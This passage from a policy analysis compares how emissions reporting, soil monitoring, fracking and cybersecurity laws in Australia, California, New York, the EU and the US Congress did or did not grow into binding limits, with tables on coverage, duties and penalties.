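Labor returned to office in 2022 and tightened the mechanism its opponents had created, rather than propose another carbon price. From July 2023 the baselines began to fall by 4.9 percentage points a year until 2030, and companies that emitted less than their baselines could earn and sell credits. The Greens voted for the change after winning a ceiling on the covered sites' total emissions. By March 2024 Australia's reporting act had a separate part on these "designated large facilities".

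A factory with steady output and a starting baseline of 200,000 tonnes had a limit of 190,200 tonnes in 2023–24 and will have a limit of 131,400 in 2029–30. If it kept emitting 200,000 tonnes a year, it would need credits for 9,800 tonnes in the first year and 68,600 in the last. At A$75 a credit, the price at which the government first offered to sell them, its yearly bill would rise from A$735,000 to about A$5.1 million. The 2012 price would have cost the same factory A$4.6 million immediately, unless it qualified for free permits. The Safeguard Mechanism was much easier to introduce because it charged only for the excess, but its cost will approach that of the 2012 price by the end of the decade.

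| Point | Reporting act, 2007 | Carbon price, 2012–14 | Safeguard Mechanism, 2016 | After the 2023 reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Sites above 25,000 tonnes; large corporate groups | About 350 emitters | Sites above 100,000 tonnes | Sites above 100,000 tonnes |
| What they must do | Report emissions and energy | Pay for each tonne | Stay within a baseline or buy credits | Stay within a falling baseline or buy credits |
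| Who checks | Regulator, which may order an outside audit | Regulator, using the reports | Regulator, using the reports | Regulator, using the reports |
| What happens if they fail | Fine of up to A$220,000 | Charge of 130% of the price | Court-ordered fines | Fine of up to A$275 a tonne |

Emissions from the covered sites fell by about 2% in the first year of the reform, to 136 million tonnes. Australia's experience gives the sequencing argument limited support. Emissions reporting did not win votes in 2009 or protect the carbon price in 2014. But it let a government hostile to carbon pricing set limits for individual sites quickly, and the next government could tighten those limits without building a new scheme. Fourteen years passed between the first Senate defeat and a limit that tightened every year, and each important step followed a change of government.

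### California put reporting and the limit in one law

California started with a voluntary register. A 2000 law created the California Climate Action Registry, a non-profit body with which companies could record their emissions after an outside verifier had checked them. Joining offered some protection to companies that cut their emissions early. Such a company might later face a limit based on its already low figures, while a slower rival's limit was based on higher ones. The state promised to use its best efforts to see that registered companies got credit for early cuts under any future rules.

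California set binding requirements for other sources before it made factories report their emissions. In 2002 legislators ordered limits on greenhouse gases from new cars and required utilities to buy more renewable electricity. Neither measure depended on the registry, so the state's climate policy did not result only from its emissions records.

AB 32, which Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger signed in September 2006, required California to bring its emissions back to 1990 levels by 2020. It required the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator, to write mandatory reporting rules by the start of 2008 and to have limits in force by 2012. The board had to use the registry's methods where it could, and companies that had already joined the registry would not have to change their reporting significantly. The registry had therefore lowered the cost of reporting for some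 of the companies AB 32 would regulate, and given them a reason to prefer rules based on what they already did.

The board chose emissions trading as one of its main tools. From 2013, power plants and large industrial sites emitting at least 25,000 tonnes had to comply, and suppliers of petrol and natural gas were added in 2015. Independent verifiers check the emissions reports. A company that misses a deadline for handing in permits owes four for each one missing. This law is far stronger than the registry on the four points, because coverage is compulsory, emissions are limited, outside checks are routine and the penalty is severe.

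In 2010 oil companies financed Proposition 23, a California ballot measure that would have suspended AB 32 until state unemployment had stayed at or below 5.5% for a year. More than 60% of voters rejected it. The state's trading scheme had not yet started, whereas Australians voting in 2013 were already living with a carbon price, which Abbott blamed for their electricity bills.

In 2016 the Legislature set a target of cutting emissions to 40% below 1990 levels by 2030, and in 2017 it extended the carbon market to 2030 with a two-thirds majority. In return for industry's support, the 2017 law barred local air districts from imposing their own carbon dioxide limits on sites in the market. In September 2025 Governor Newsom signed a law extending the market again, to 2045. Statewide emissions fell below the 1990 level in 2016, four years early, partly because of cheaper renewable power and the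 lasting effects of the 2008 recession.

California fits the sequencing argument best of these cases, but its registry was probably a small part of why the state capped emissions. In 2007 more than 30 American states joined a shared voluntary registry that built on California's, and most of them never capped companies' emissions. California also had a legislature that wanted a cap, a Republican governor who agreed, and almost no coal industry to oppose it.

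### Congress ordered reports and never passed the cap

Senators John McCain, a Republican, and Joe Lieberman, a Democrat, brought the first vote on a federal cap. Their bill would have returned emissions to 2000 levels by 2010, according to AIP's *Senate Votes Against Mandatory Greenhouse Gas Emissions Controls* (2003). The sponsors said beforehand that they would count more than 40 votes as a success, and the bill failed 43 to 55. AIP's *Senate Roll Call Vote on Greenhouse Gases Control Amendment* (2003) lists six Republicans in favor and ten Democrats against. McCain predicted that "we'll win over time", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Casts Historic Vote on McCain-Lieberman Global Warming Bill* (2003). A second attempt in June 2005 received 38 votes.

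Legislators then tried to require only reporting. The Center for Effective Government's *EPA Bucks White House and Plans for Registry on Greenhouse Gases* describes two 2007 bills. One would have made publicly traded companies report their emissions to EPA and to investors, and the other would have added greenhouse gases to the Toxics Release Inventory. Neither bill advanced, so supporters put a reporting provision in the fiscal 2008 budget law, which President George W. Bush signed on 26 December 2007. The law gave EPA at least $3.5 million to write a mandatory reporting rule, with a draft due in nine months and a final version in 18. A clause in a budget law is much easier to pass than a separate climate bill, because few legislators will reject the whole budget over it.

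Senators Dianne Feinstein and Barbara Boxer called the register an "important first step" towards the data a national trading scheme would need, according to Foley & Lardner's *Facilities in "All Sectors of the Economy"*, a law firm's note for companies. EPA issued the rule in September 2009, covering sites that emitted at least 25,000 tonnes a year, as well as suppliers of fuels and industrial gases.

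Congress twice failed to follow monitoring with binding limits on emissions. In June 2008 an emissions trading bill failed in the Senate on a procedural vote to end debate (Ramseur 2008, *Greenhouse Gas Reduction*). A year later the House voted 219 to 212 for a bill by Henry Waxman and Edward Markey to cut emissions to 17% below 2005 levels by 2020. Senate leaders gave up on a companion bill in July 2010 because they could not find the 60 votes needed to end debate. The first reports under EPA's rule came in 2011, too late to affect the vote they were meant to inform, as also happened in Australia.

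The authority for binding limits on greenhouse gases came from the Clean Air Act, which is older than the reporting mandate. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that the act already covered these gases, and EPA later used it to regulate cars, power plants, and oil and gas sites. *EPA Proposes to End Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (Jenks and Dewey, 2025) explains that the agency drew on the reports to set standards for power plants, oil and gas facilities, and landfills. The data helped show what each industry could reasonably achieve.

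Hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners, are the clearest American example of a limit built on the reports. In 2020 Congress ordered an 85% cut in their production and use by 2036, measured largely against 2011 to 2013 levels. Legislators could use that baseline because suppliers had been reporting since 2011. Chemical companies that had developed substitutes supported the cut, so one barrier in the sequencing argument was already low.

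The same method failed with methane. In 2022 Congress imposed a charge on oil and gas companies whose reported methane emissions exceeded set levels. A company that reported more methane had previously risked embarrassment, but now it could also owe money. In March 2025, before any company had paid, Congress cancelled EPA's rule for collecting the charge. In July it postponed the charge so that it would first apply to emissions reported for 2034.

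### When the limits went, so did the case for counting

On 12 September 2025, EPA proposed to end greenhouse gas reporting for 46 of the 47 kinds of source. Its *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025) would also suspend most oil and gas reporting until 2034, when the methane charge is due to start, and estimates the savings at $303 million a year. Oil and gas companies would save $256 million of this, and all other industries would save $47 million. If only 5,000 of the roughly 8,000 reporting sites and suppliers shared that $47 million, each would save about $9,400 a year.

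EPA (2025) justified the proposal partly by arguing that the programme was "not directly related to a potential regulation". But EPA decides which regulations are possible. *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (EPA, 2026) withdrew the scientific finding on which the agency's vehicle limits rested, and repealed those limits. In September, EPA (2026) repealed most of the 2024 limits on power plants and proposed to rescind the rest. A reporting rule defended as groundwork for limits becomes hard to defend once a government has abandoned those limits.

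The data have other uses. Jenks and Dewey point out that states rely on them for their own inventories, that California uses them to validate its figures, and that companies claiming a tax credit for storing carbon dioxide must report through the programme. EPA replied that others could collect the data they needed. Australia's reporting act had a similar range of users and survived the repeal of the carbon price intact, so the range of users alone doesn't explain the difference.

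The legal form of the two programmes probably matters more. Australia's duty to report is in its own act, so abolishing it would take a majority in both houses of Parliament. The American duty is in an agency rule. EPA's *Mandatory GHG Reporting Rulemaking*, an early briefing, quotes Congress's instruction to "use its existing authority under the Clean Air Act". Congress therefore funded a rule without writing a lasting duty into the statute, which made the mandate easy to pass in 2007 but left it exposed to repeal in 2025.

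EPA's main legal argument could also restrict later administrations. The agency contends that the Clean Air Act does not allow continuous reporting unless it is closely tied to a specific purpose in the statute. Jenks and Dewey warn that if courts agreed this is the best reading, a future administration could not easily restore the programme. EPA also argued, as a fallback, that it may collect the data but does not have to. A ruling on that ground would let a later administration restart the programme.

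Not all companies have welcomed the proposal. Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* notes that many industry comments asked EPA to keep at least part of the programme, while some states were expanding their own. Santarsiero's *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (2026) reports that the oil and gas industry tried to save the federal system while seeking weaker methane reporting. This fits Fung and colleagues' argument that companies that have paid for reporting systems often come to value them. Gas exporters, for instance, need credible figures for foreign buyers.

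The repeal has been slow. EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved the due date for reports on 2025 emissions from March to 30 October 2026. The agency expected to finish the repeal by then, as Chemnick (2026) reported in *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*. On 8 October, EPA (2026) moved the date again, to 10 March 2027, because it was still considering the comments. The duty to report therefore remained in the regulations that autumn, but nobody had yet had to file for 2025. The delay most affected the kinds of source added by a 2024 rule, whose first reporting year was 2025 (EPA, *Rulemaking Notices for GHG Reporting*). Makers of ceramics, one of the groups added, may never have to file a report.

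### A soil law with most of the duties removed

The soil directive that the European Commission proposed in 2006 was more ambitious than the law the EU eventually passed. It would have required governments to find the areas where soil was eroding, losing organic matter or becoming compacted or salty, set their own targets for reducing the damage, and adopt programmes to meet them. Governments would also have had to list contaminated sites and clean them up. Anyone selling land where certain polluting businesses had operated would have had to provide a report on the state of the soil.

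The governments that blocked the EU's proposed Soil Framework Directive argued that soil, unlike air or water, mostly stays within a country's borders, so national law should deal with it. They also objected to the cost. Some, including Germany and the Netherlands, already had soil laws and saw little to gain. The argument about borders is partly right, but eroded soil ends up in shared rivers, and the carbon that soil loses warms every country.

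The European Commission promised a "Soil Health Law" in 2021, but the proposal it published in July 2023 was called the Soil Monitoring Law. Many governments and members of the European Parliament still found it too strong. It would have required governments to define sustainable ways of managing soil and gradually apply them to all managed land. Negotiators removed this duty after farmers' protests across Europe in early 2024. The Parliament gave final approval in October 2025, and the law took effect that December.

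| Point | Directive proposed in 2006 | Soil Monitoring Law, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | National governments, and sellers of some polluted land | National governments |
| Main duty | Set targets for reducing soil damage and adopt programmes to meet them | Measure soil health by common methods and assess the results |
| Contaminated sites | List them and clean them up | List them and deal with unacceptable risks |
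| Long-term goal | Each government's own targets | Healthy soils by 2050, as an aspiration |
| Who checks | Commission, from governments' reports | Commission, from governments' reports and comparable data |
| What happens if they fail | Commission can sue the government | Commission can sue the government |

The 2025 law improves on the 2006 draft by giving the EU common measures for soil, including for some pollutants such as PFAS. The draft left governments much more freedom in how they measured their soil, so their results might not have been comparable. The 2025 law's duties on contaminated sites also go beyond disclosure. But it places no new obligations on farmers and other landowners, and a government that finds its soil in poor health does not have to restore it by any date.

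The soil monitoring law probably did not keep out a stronger one. It replaced no existing law, and the Commission had no soil bill before the Council in the nine years between withdrawing its earlier proposal and making the new one. The monitoring law was probably the strongest law that enough governments would accept. It will not be clear until the 2030s whether the data will help anyone win binding targets, because governments have until December 2028 to write the law into national legislation and the first full assessments are due around 2031.

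## What followed failed attempts to restrict fracking?

The emissions and soil laws differ so much that it is hard to say why some of them grew. Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, allows a closer comparison, because New York, California and the federal government faced the same technology in the same years. In all three cases, a proposal to restrict it failed, and officials asked experts for advice. New York decided to ban the main form of fracking four years after its veto. California regulated fracking for about a decade before ending new permits, and Congress never passed a law restricting it.

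To frack a well, a company pumps water, sand and chemicals into it at high pressure to crack the rock. The sand holds the cracks open so oil or gas can flow out. Combined with wells that turn sideways through a layer of shale, the method made huge deposits worth drilling. The United States had about 23,000 fracked wells in 2000 and 300,000 by 2015, according to Ballotpedia's *Fracturing Responsibility and Awareness of Chemicals Act*. Opponents fear that chemicals or methane will reach drinking water through spills and badly sealed wells, that people nearby will breathe polluted air, and that injecting the wastewater underground will set off earthquakes. Supporters reply that most shale lies thousands of feet below any drinking water and that cheap gas has replaced dirtier coal. Much of the dispute is about how often these harms occur, which few people had measured around 2010.

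### New York vetoed a pause but already had one

In 2008 Governor David Paterson ordered New York's Department of Environmental Conservation to update its 1992 environmental review of gas drilling to cover high-volume fracking. Under state law the department could not issue permits for the technique until it finished the review. That rule had more effect on fracking than anything the Legislature or the governor did in 2010.

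Legislators also passed a bill for an explicit pause. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8129* (2010) would have stopped all new fracking permits in shale and similar rock until 15 May 2011. The bill's sponsor, Antoine Thompson, reported a Senate vote of 48 to 9 in *Thompson Offers Responsible Hydro-Fracking Legislation* (2010). LegiScan's *NY S08129* (2010) gives the Assembly vote as 93 to 43, seven votes short of the 100 needed there to override a veto.

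Paterson vetoed the bill in December 2010, with less than three weeks left in office. He argued that it would eliminate jobs in drilling that had not been shown to do harm, and that its moratorium was "principally symbolic" (statement quoted in Zeller 2010, *New York Governor Vetoes Fracking Bill*). His *Executive Order No. 41* instead required the department to revise its draft review by about 1 June 2011 and then take public comment for at least 30 days. The order covered only high-volume fracking in horizontal wells. Senator Liz Krueger objected that gas companies could simply drill more wells of other kinds (Krueger 2010, *Statement From Senator Krueger Regarding Governor's Veto of Hydrofracking Legislation*).

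The order covered a narrower range of wells than the bill but lasted longer. The bill would have expired in mid-May, while the order could not end before July. The order changed little, and the bill would have changed little too, because the department already had about 58 applications on hold. Pete Grannis called the order "more of a political cover", ProPublica's *Executive Order Suspending Fracking Brings Little Change* reported. Grannis had reason to be bitter, since Paterson had dismissed him as head of the department that October, but the existing hold on applications supports his view.

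The review at first seemed likely to end in permission. In 2011 the department proposed allowing high-volume fracking across most of the state's part of the Marcellus Shale, the main gas deposit, with exclusions such as the watersheds that supply New York City and Syracuse. In a leaked analysis from February 2012, the health department expected the proposed safeguards to keep people from being exposed to chemicals during normal operations, according to JD Supra, a site for lawyers' articles. The environmental commissioner, Joe Martens, then asked the health department for a full review.

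On 17 December 2014 the acting health commissioner, Howard Zucker, advised against fracking and called it "reckless to proceed in New York" without better research. According to the New York State Department of Environmental Conservation's *New York State Department of Health Completes Review of High-volume Hydraulic Fracturing* (2014), he did so because the reviewers were uncertain how likely harm was and whether safeguards would work, and expected it to take years to find out. Joe Martens, the environmental conservation commissioner, added that the areas excluded from drilling and a growing number of town bans had reduced the economic benefits, and announced that the state would prohibit fracking.

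The same health department had reached nearly opposite conclusions within three years. Researchers had published more studies, but the question had also changed. The 2012 analysis assessed whether the safeguards would work in normal operations, and the 2014 review assessed whether enough was known to be confident. The political situation was different too, as Governor Andrew Cuomo, Paterson's successor, had just won re-election after a primary challenger made opposition to fracking part of her campaign.

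Martens issued the formal ban on 29 June 2015, after nearly seven years of review. Babst Calland's *New York Formally Bans High-Volume Hydraulic Fracturing to Develop Marcellus Shale* counts more than 260,000 public comments. Critics in the National Law Review complained that the ban rested on vague claims about a health risk that nobody had quantified. That is a fair description, and Zucker had more or less conceded it, but the state argued that an unquantified risk was reason enough to wait.

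In April 2020 New York legislators wrote the state's fracking ban into law as part of the budget. *Hydrofracking Ban Codified in New York* explains that the statute also suspended applications to frack with gelled propane, which a company could have used instead of water. When another company planned to use carbon dioxide, legislators passed a bill to forbid that too (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the environmental conservation law*), and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2024. New York's restriction began as an order about paperwork and expanded at each step into a ban that also covers substitutes for water.

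Opponents of New York's fracking ban were still contesting it in 2026. Landowners went to court that year, claiming that the ban amounts to a taking of their property, and soon added Governor Hochul as a defendant, according to *NY Gov. Hochul Added as Defendant in Frack Ban "Taking" Lawsuit* (2026) from Marcellus Drilling News, which supports the industry. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor that year, promised to lift the ban (Adams (2026), *Blakeman slams Hochul's energy rebates and vows to lift fracking ban*). A governor might have undone the 2015 decision by ordering a new review, but since 2020 the Legislature has had to agree to lift the ban.

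### California regulated first and stopped later

California already had a large oil industry, and companies there had fracked wells for decades without rules specific to fracking. Legislators considered eleven bills, some proposing a moratorium, and only SB 4 survived, according to a report from the UC Davis School of Law.

The version of SB 4 that a committee analysed in April 2013 (California Legislature, *SB 4*, 2013) would have stopped the state from issuing fracking permits from 1 January 2015 until an independent scientific study was finished. The final text kept the study but dropped the pause on permits. Oil & Gas Journal's *California sets new rules for hydraulic fracturing* describes how Governor Jerry Brown steered the law through as an alternative to a moratorium while environmental groups and the oil industry both criticised it. The study came out in July 2015, so on the same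 timetable the pause would have lasted about six months.

The law Brown signed on 20 September 2013 still did much more than require transparency. Companies needed a permit, valid for one year, for each fracking or acid treatment. They had to warn neighbours, test groundwater, and disclose the identity and quantity of every chemical. State inspectors had to make random spot checks (California Legislature's *SB-4*), and violations could cost $10,000 to $25,000 a day. Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Government* quoted an industry response that described the law as going further than necessary but as a welcome platform for future development. Supporters of a moratorium tried again with the California Legislature's *SB 1132* (2014), which failed in the Senate.

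The California Council on Science and Technology, a non-profit that advises the state, studied fracking there with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. *An Independent Scientific Assessment of Well Stimulation in California* (Long, Birkholzer and colleagues, 2015) found that about a fifth of the state's oil and gas came from fracked wells, nearly all of them in a few fields in Kern County. A typical treatment used about 140,000 gallons of water, far less than the millions common in other states. New York's ban starts at 300,000 gallons, so it would not have applied to the average Californian well.

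Long and colleagues concluded that most of the harm associated with fracking, such as polluted air near homes and the disposal of wastewater in unlined pits, came from the oil and gas production it made possible and would occur at any productive well. Fracking's direct effects seemed small, but hardly anyone had looked for them. Companies could use hazardous chemicals almost without restriction, including many that nobody had tested for toxicity, and much of California's fracking took place at shallow depths, closer to groundwater. The study recommended limiting the most dangerous chemicals and considering minimum distances between wells and homes. Environmental groups could cite it, as NRDC's *Independent Scientific Study Released on California Fracking and Oil Well Stimulation* (2015) did, but it gave little support for banning fracking while leaving other drilling alone.

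In April 2021 a California Senate committee rejected a bill to ban fracking and several other methods of extraction. Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, co-wrote the bill. Within two weeks Governor Newsom told the state's oil regulator to stop issuing fracking permits by 2024. The regulator began refusing applications that summer and put the ban into its regulations in October 2024. The defeat in the Legislature led to a binding ban, though a narrower one than the bill proposed, because the governor could act without legislators.

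He could do so largely because SB 4 required companies to get a permit for every treatment, which let the state end fracking by refusing permits. The research on disclosure describes laws growing in other ways, which depend on users and companies wanting better information. SB 53 gives California no similar power to refuse permits, because AI developers do not need the state's permission to train or release a model.

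In September 2022 Newsom signed a separate law, SB 1137, which forbids new wells within 3,200 feet of homes, schools and hospitals. A second panel of scientists, which advised the oil regulator on public health, had found strong evidence of harm within that distance. Oil companies collected enough signatures for a referendum, which suspended the law until they withdrew the measure in June 2024. The law follows the 2015 study's reasoning more closely than the fracking ban does, because it applies to new wells whether or not they are fracked.

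Oil companies sued over both the refused permits and the regulation, and on 8 October 2026 a Kern County judge issued a tentative ruling that the ban is invalid. Center for Biological Diversity's *Tentative Court Decision Invalidates California’s Landmark Fracking Ban* (2026) quotes the judge's main criticism, that the regulator had not shown an "evidence-based connection" between the harms and a statewide ban. Part of the difficulty is that the 2015 study attributed most of the harm to oil production in general. If the ruling became final, the regulator would have to reconsider applications it refused five years ago.

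Meanwhile, the state has made ordinary drilling easier. A 2025 law allows Kern County to approve up to 2,000 new wells a year, and permits there have surged, according to *New California state law fuels a dramatic surge in Kern County* (Belsky, 2026). Consumer Watchdog, a group that opposes drilling, counted 433 statewide approvals in the first nine months of 2026, up 277%, in its press release *Rising Approvals Of Oil Drilling Permits Underscore Governor Newsom's Expansion* (2026).

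### Congress left the subject to the states and a website

In 2005 Congress exempted fracking from the Safe Drinking Water Act, the main federal law protecting tap water, except when companies injected diesel fuel. In June 2009 Democrats in both houses introduced the FRAC Act to remove the exemption and make companies disclose their chemicals, which they had mostly kept as trade secrets (Lustgarten (2009), in *FRAC Act*). The bill died in committee. ProPublica's *Fracturing Responsibility and Awareness of Chemicals Act* (2019) lists the Senate version of December 2019 and five similar bills from other Congresses. LegiScan's *US SB865* (2017) lists 11 sponsors for the 2017 version, all Democrats. Sponsors kept reintroducing the bill without the concessions that veto bargaining would predict, perhaps because it never came close enough to passing for anyone to bargain over it.

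In 2011 the Energy Department gave an expert panel, led by the chemist and former CIA director John Deutch, 90 days to find ways of making shale gas safer. Physics Today's *To protect the environment from shale gas drilling, panel urges voluntary actions* reports that the panel called for more public disclosure and common best practices across the industry. A group of scientists complained that six of the seven members had financial ties to the industry. Even so, the panel's second report, in November, warned of "excessive environmental impacts" without sustained action, according to Mondaq's *Second Department of Energy Fracking Study Report Issued*. The panel also said companies seemed ready to accept mandatory disclosure of all their fracking chemicals on federal land (Occupational Health & Safety's *Shale Gas Advisory Board Completes Final Report* (2011)). But it could only advise the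 energy secretary, who did not regulate drilling.

Disclosure of fracking chemicals went ahead without Congress. In April 2011 two associations of state officials opened FracFocus, a website on which companies list the chemicals they pump into each well. Reporting was voluntary at first, but Texas, Colorado and eventually more than 20 states required it, in many cases through FracFocus. Coverage depends on the state, and each state sets its own penalties. The main duty is to list chemicals, and few states check the lists. Most state disclosure laws let companies withhold trade secrets, but California's SB 4 does not let them withhold a chemical's identity on those grounds. In 2015 EPA analysed about 39,000 FracFocus reports and found that more than 70% left out at least one ingredient.

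In March 2015 the Obama administration tried to set binding requirements for fracking on federal and tribal land. The Bureau of Land Management, which oversees drilling there, issued a rule requiring companies to test that their wells were sealed, store wastewater in tanks and disclose their chemicals. The rule would have covered most new wells on this land, since the bureau estimated that companies had fracked about 90% of the 2,800 wells they drilled there in 2013 (Bureau of Land Management, *BLM Proposes to Rescind Rule on Hydraulic Fracturing*, 2017).

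No company ever had to obey the Bureau of Land Management's rule on fracking on federal and Indian lands. Four states sued, and a federal judge in Wyoming suspended the rule and then struck it down in June 2016, as The Washington Times (2017) reported. He held that Congress had not given the bureau the authority to issue it, citing the 2005 exemption as evidence of what Congress wanted. An appeals court set his judgment aside in 2017 without deciding whether he was right, because the Trump administration was already planning to drop the rule. The bureau's *Oil and Gas; Hydraulic Fracturing on Federal and Indian Lands* (2017) repealed the rule that December on the ground that its costs were not justified.

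The bureau also justified the repeal by noting that all 32 states with federal oil and gas leases had some fracking rules, though these were weaker than the federal rule. The new administration had promised to cut energy regulation and would very probably have repealed the rule anyway.

| Point | New York's ban, 2015 and 2020 | California's SB 4, 2013 | California's limits in 2024 | Federal lands rule, 2015 |
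|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Anyone using 300,000 gallons or more of water per well | Anyone fracking a well or treating it with acid | Anyone fracking a well; anyone drilling a new one near homes | Companies fracking on federal and tribal land |
| What they must do | Not do it | Get a permit, disclose chemicals, warn neighbours, test groundwater | Stop fracking; keep new wells 3,200 feet away | Test wells, store wastewater in tanks, disclose chemicals |
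| Who checks | State, by refusing permits | State, with random spot checks | State, by refusing permits | Bureau of Land Management |
| What happens if they fail | State penalties for drilling without a permit | $10,000 to $25,000 a day | Same as SB 4 for fracking | Nothing, as courts blocked the rule |

### Why the outcomes differ

Expert findings explain surprisingly little of what followed. New York's health reviewers, California's scientists and the federal panel all described real risks and thin evidence, but none of them showed that fracking was too dangerous to allow under any rules. EPA's national study, published in draft in June 2015, found many ways fracking could harm drinking water but no sign of widespread damage. New York went ahead with its ban that month anyway. The New York State Department of Environmental Conservation's *DEC Statement on EPA High-Volume Hydraulic Fracturing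 Assessment* pointed out that the department's own review had also covered air, health and community character.

The pause probably mattered more, because it determined which side had to provide the evidence. Suppose scientists think there is a 30% chance that fracking seriously harms people living nearby. On that evidence, a state that allows a new activity only if the chance of serious harm is below 10% will refuse fracking, while a state that stops an existing activity only if the chance is above 50% will let it continue. New York's reviewers wrote that fracking should not proceed without conclusive studies to rule out the health concerns. The Californian judge instead asked for evidence strong enough to justify a ban.

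A pause also gave opponents time. New York's department received about 13,000 comments on its 2009 draft and some 20 times as many by 2015. In between, dozens of towns passed bans, while companies drilled in Pennsylvania. By 2014, a ban in New York disappointed landowners who had hoped for royalties, but it closed no high-volume wells.

This makes it hard to separate the effect of the pause from the effect of the industry's size. New York had little to lose, while California had thousands of jobs in Kern County and wells that were already producing. California's record since 2021 also fits the industry-size explanation, because the state ended new fracking permits but allowed more ordinary wells, which matter more to its oil industry.

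Maryland and North Carolina, which had little or no shale gas drilling, also held off on fracking while they studied it. Maryland's agencies concluded in 2014 that fracking could go ahead under strict rules, but legislators banned it in 2017. North Carolina's officials reached a similar conclusion in 2012, and the legislature voted to allow fracking over the governor's veto. A pause and a small industry therefore make a ban possible without making it likely, and much still depends on which party controls the legislature.

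A lack of clear legal authority best explains why federal restrictions on fracking failed. New York's governor controlled the department that issued permits, and California's governor gained the same power through SB 4. President Obama controlled the Bureau of Land Management, but Congress had removed the EPA's main power over fracking in 2005, and opponents could argue that Congress had meant to keep every federal agency out. The FRAC Act would have settled that question, but it never reached a vote.

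State power also has limits. In August 2026 the California Coastal Commission voted unanimously against a plan for the state's first offshore fracking in more than a decade. In *California regulators object to offshore fracking proposal*, Baustin (2026) expected a clash with the Trump administration. Two months earlier the federal government had opened public land in California to new oil and gas leases (CBS News, *Bureau of Land Management opens public California land*, 2026). If the tentative ruling against California's blanket fracking ban became final, the state would lose the ban but could still use SB 4 to refuse particular fracking permits.

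## Did narrow cybersecurity and privacy laws grow?

New York and California could stop fracking because companies needed a permit for it, but no permit is needed to run a power company's computers or collect people's home addresses. Stronger rules on cybersecurity and privacy therefore had to come from legislators, voters or agencies that already regulated an industry. Congress rejected general cybersecurity standards in 2012 but required companies to report attacks in a 2022 law. It has never passed a general privacy law for private companies. California passed one in 2018, and voters strengthened it in 2020.

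### A cybersecurity bill weakened before its first vote

Private companies own many critical infrastructure systems in the United States, such as power grids, banks, pipelines and waterworks. In February 2012 Senator Joe Lieberman and three other committee leaders introduced the Cybersecurity Act, S. 2105, to make the most important of these systems harder to attack. They presented it as the product of three years of hearings and negotiations, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Committee Leaders Offer Bipartisan, Comprehensive Bill*.

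The Department of Homeland Security would first have ranked industries by risk, then designated only those systems whose failure could cause an extraordinary number of deaths, catastrophic economic damage or a severe loss of national security. Within a year it would have written performance requirements for each sector, which could set the level of protection an owner had to reach but not how particular hardware or software should run. Owners would have reported incidents and, each year, either certified their own compliance or paid an outside assessor to check it. The department could have sought civil penalties, according to Hunton's *Senators Introduce Cybersecurity Act of 2012*.

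WilmerHale's *Senate Omnibus Cybersecurity Bill Emphasizes Critical Infrastructure Protection, Information-Sharing* describes several ways owners could have avoided the bill's requirements. An owner could have won an exemption by proving that a system was already secure, and the department could have decided that an industry's existing rules were enough. The bill would also have overridden state rules that required comparable practices for the same systems. Its defeat left states free to write their own rules, and in 2017 New York's financial regulator did so for banks and insurers.

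The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, fought the proposal as too expensive, according to Security Magazine's *U.S. Senate Kills Cybersecurity Act of 2012; Business Balks* (2012). *Senate Cybersecurity Bill*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, recommended that Congress first make it easier for companies to share information about threats and consider a regulatory structure later, "if needed".

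The sponsors couldn't find the 60 votes needed to end debate in the Senate, so in July they introduced a weaker bill, S. 3414. Lieberman later told the Senate that they had taken "a big step" by making the mandatory standards voluntary. Under the new bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *S.3414 CRS Summary* (2012), industry groups would propose security practices, and a council of federal agencies would approve or improve them. Companies that adopted the practices would get protection from punitive damages, faster security clearances and priority for technical help.

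The bill still required owners of the most critical systems to report significant incidents, and it let existing regulators make the practices mandatory in their own industries. A regulator that chose not to would have to explain why to Congress. Republican opponents said this removed "any semblance of voluntary", as Next TV's *Senate Votes to Consider Cybersecurity Act of 2012* paraphrased their argument. They had a point, since banks and electricity companies already had regulators that might impose the practices.

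The Senate agreed to open debate by 84 votes to 11, but on 2 August the motion to end it failed, 52 to 46. Harry Reid, the majority leader, brought the bill back after the November election. Lieberman, who managed the debate, cited new attacks that had disrupted American banks and wiped 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. On 14 November the motion failed again, 51 to 47. The roll call in the Congressional Record's *Cybersecurity Act of 2012* (2012) shows four Republicans in favour and five Democrats against. Even if every Democrat had voted yes, the motion would have had only 57 votes.

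Some of the opposition concerned procedure. Senator John McCain, who backed a rival bill on information sharing, said the Senate could move forward if it allowed five amendments, and Lieberman replied that he was sure the majority leader would accept five. Senator Dianne Feinstein said the minority had been asked for a list of amendments that summer and had never supplied one. The disagreement seems to have gone beyond procedure, because the Chamber objected in a letter that day to any programme that gave federal agencies authority over how businesses protected their computers.

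Both votes were on the weakened bill, so the Senate never voted on the mandatory standards. Guenther and Kernell found that presidents extract many of their concessions before a bill reaches them. Here a minority of senators also won concessions before the votes, but the sponsors still lost after giving up their central requirement.

### From voluntary standards to a sharing law

After promising to act alone if Congress did not, President Obama signed Executive Order 13636 on 12 February 2013, directing the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards body, to turn existing industry practices into a cybersecurity framework. NIST published the framework a year later. Companies use it to compare their defences with a common list of good practices, but nobody checks whether they do.

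The order could not do everything the bill would have done. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2013 Cybersecurity Executive Order* (2014) explains that it gave agencies no new power to regulate, and that protecting companies from lawsuits would have required Congress to change the law. It also reports critics' worry that the order might make a bill less likely to pass. No stronger bill came close to passing over the next few years, but standards would probably have stayed off the agenda even without the order, because Lieberman had retired in January 2013 and Republicans, most of whom had opposed the standards, won the Senate in 2014.

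Congress took Heritage's first step in December 2015, when it passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. The law lets companies monitor their own networks and share technical details of threats with one another and the government, and it protects them from lawsuits for doing so. Sharing is voluntary, so the law barely counts as a disclosure law on the scale used for the other cases. Industry groups supported it largely for the legal protection.

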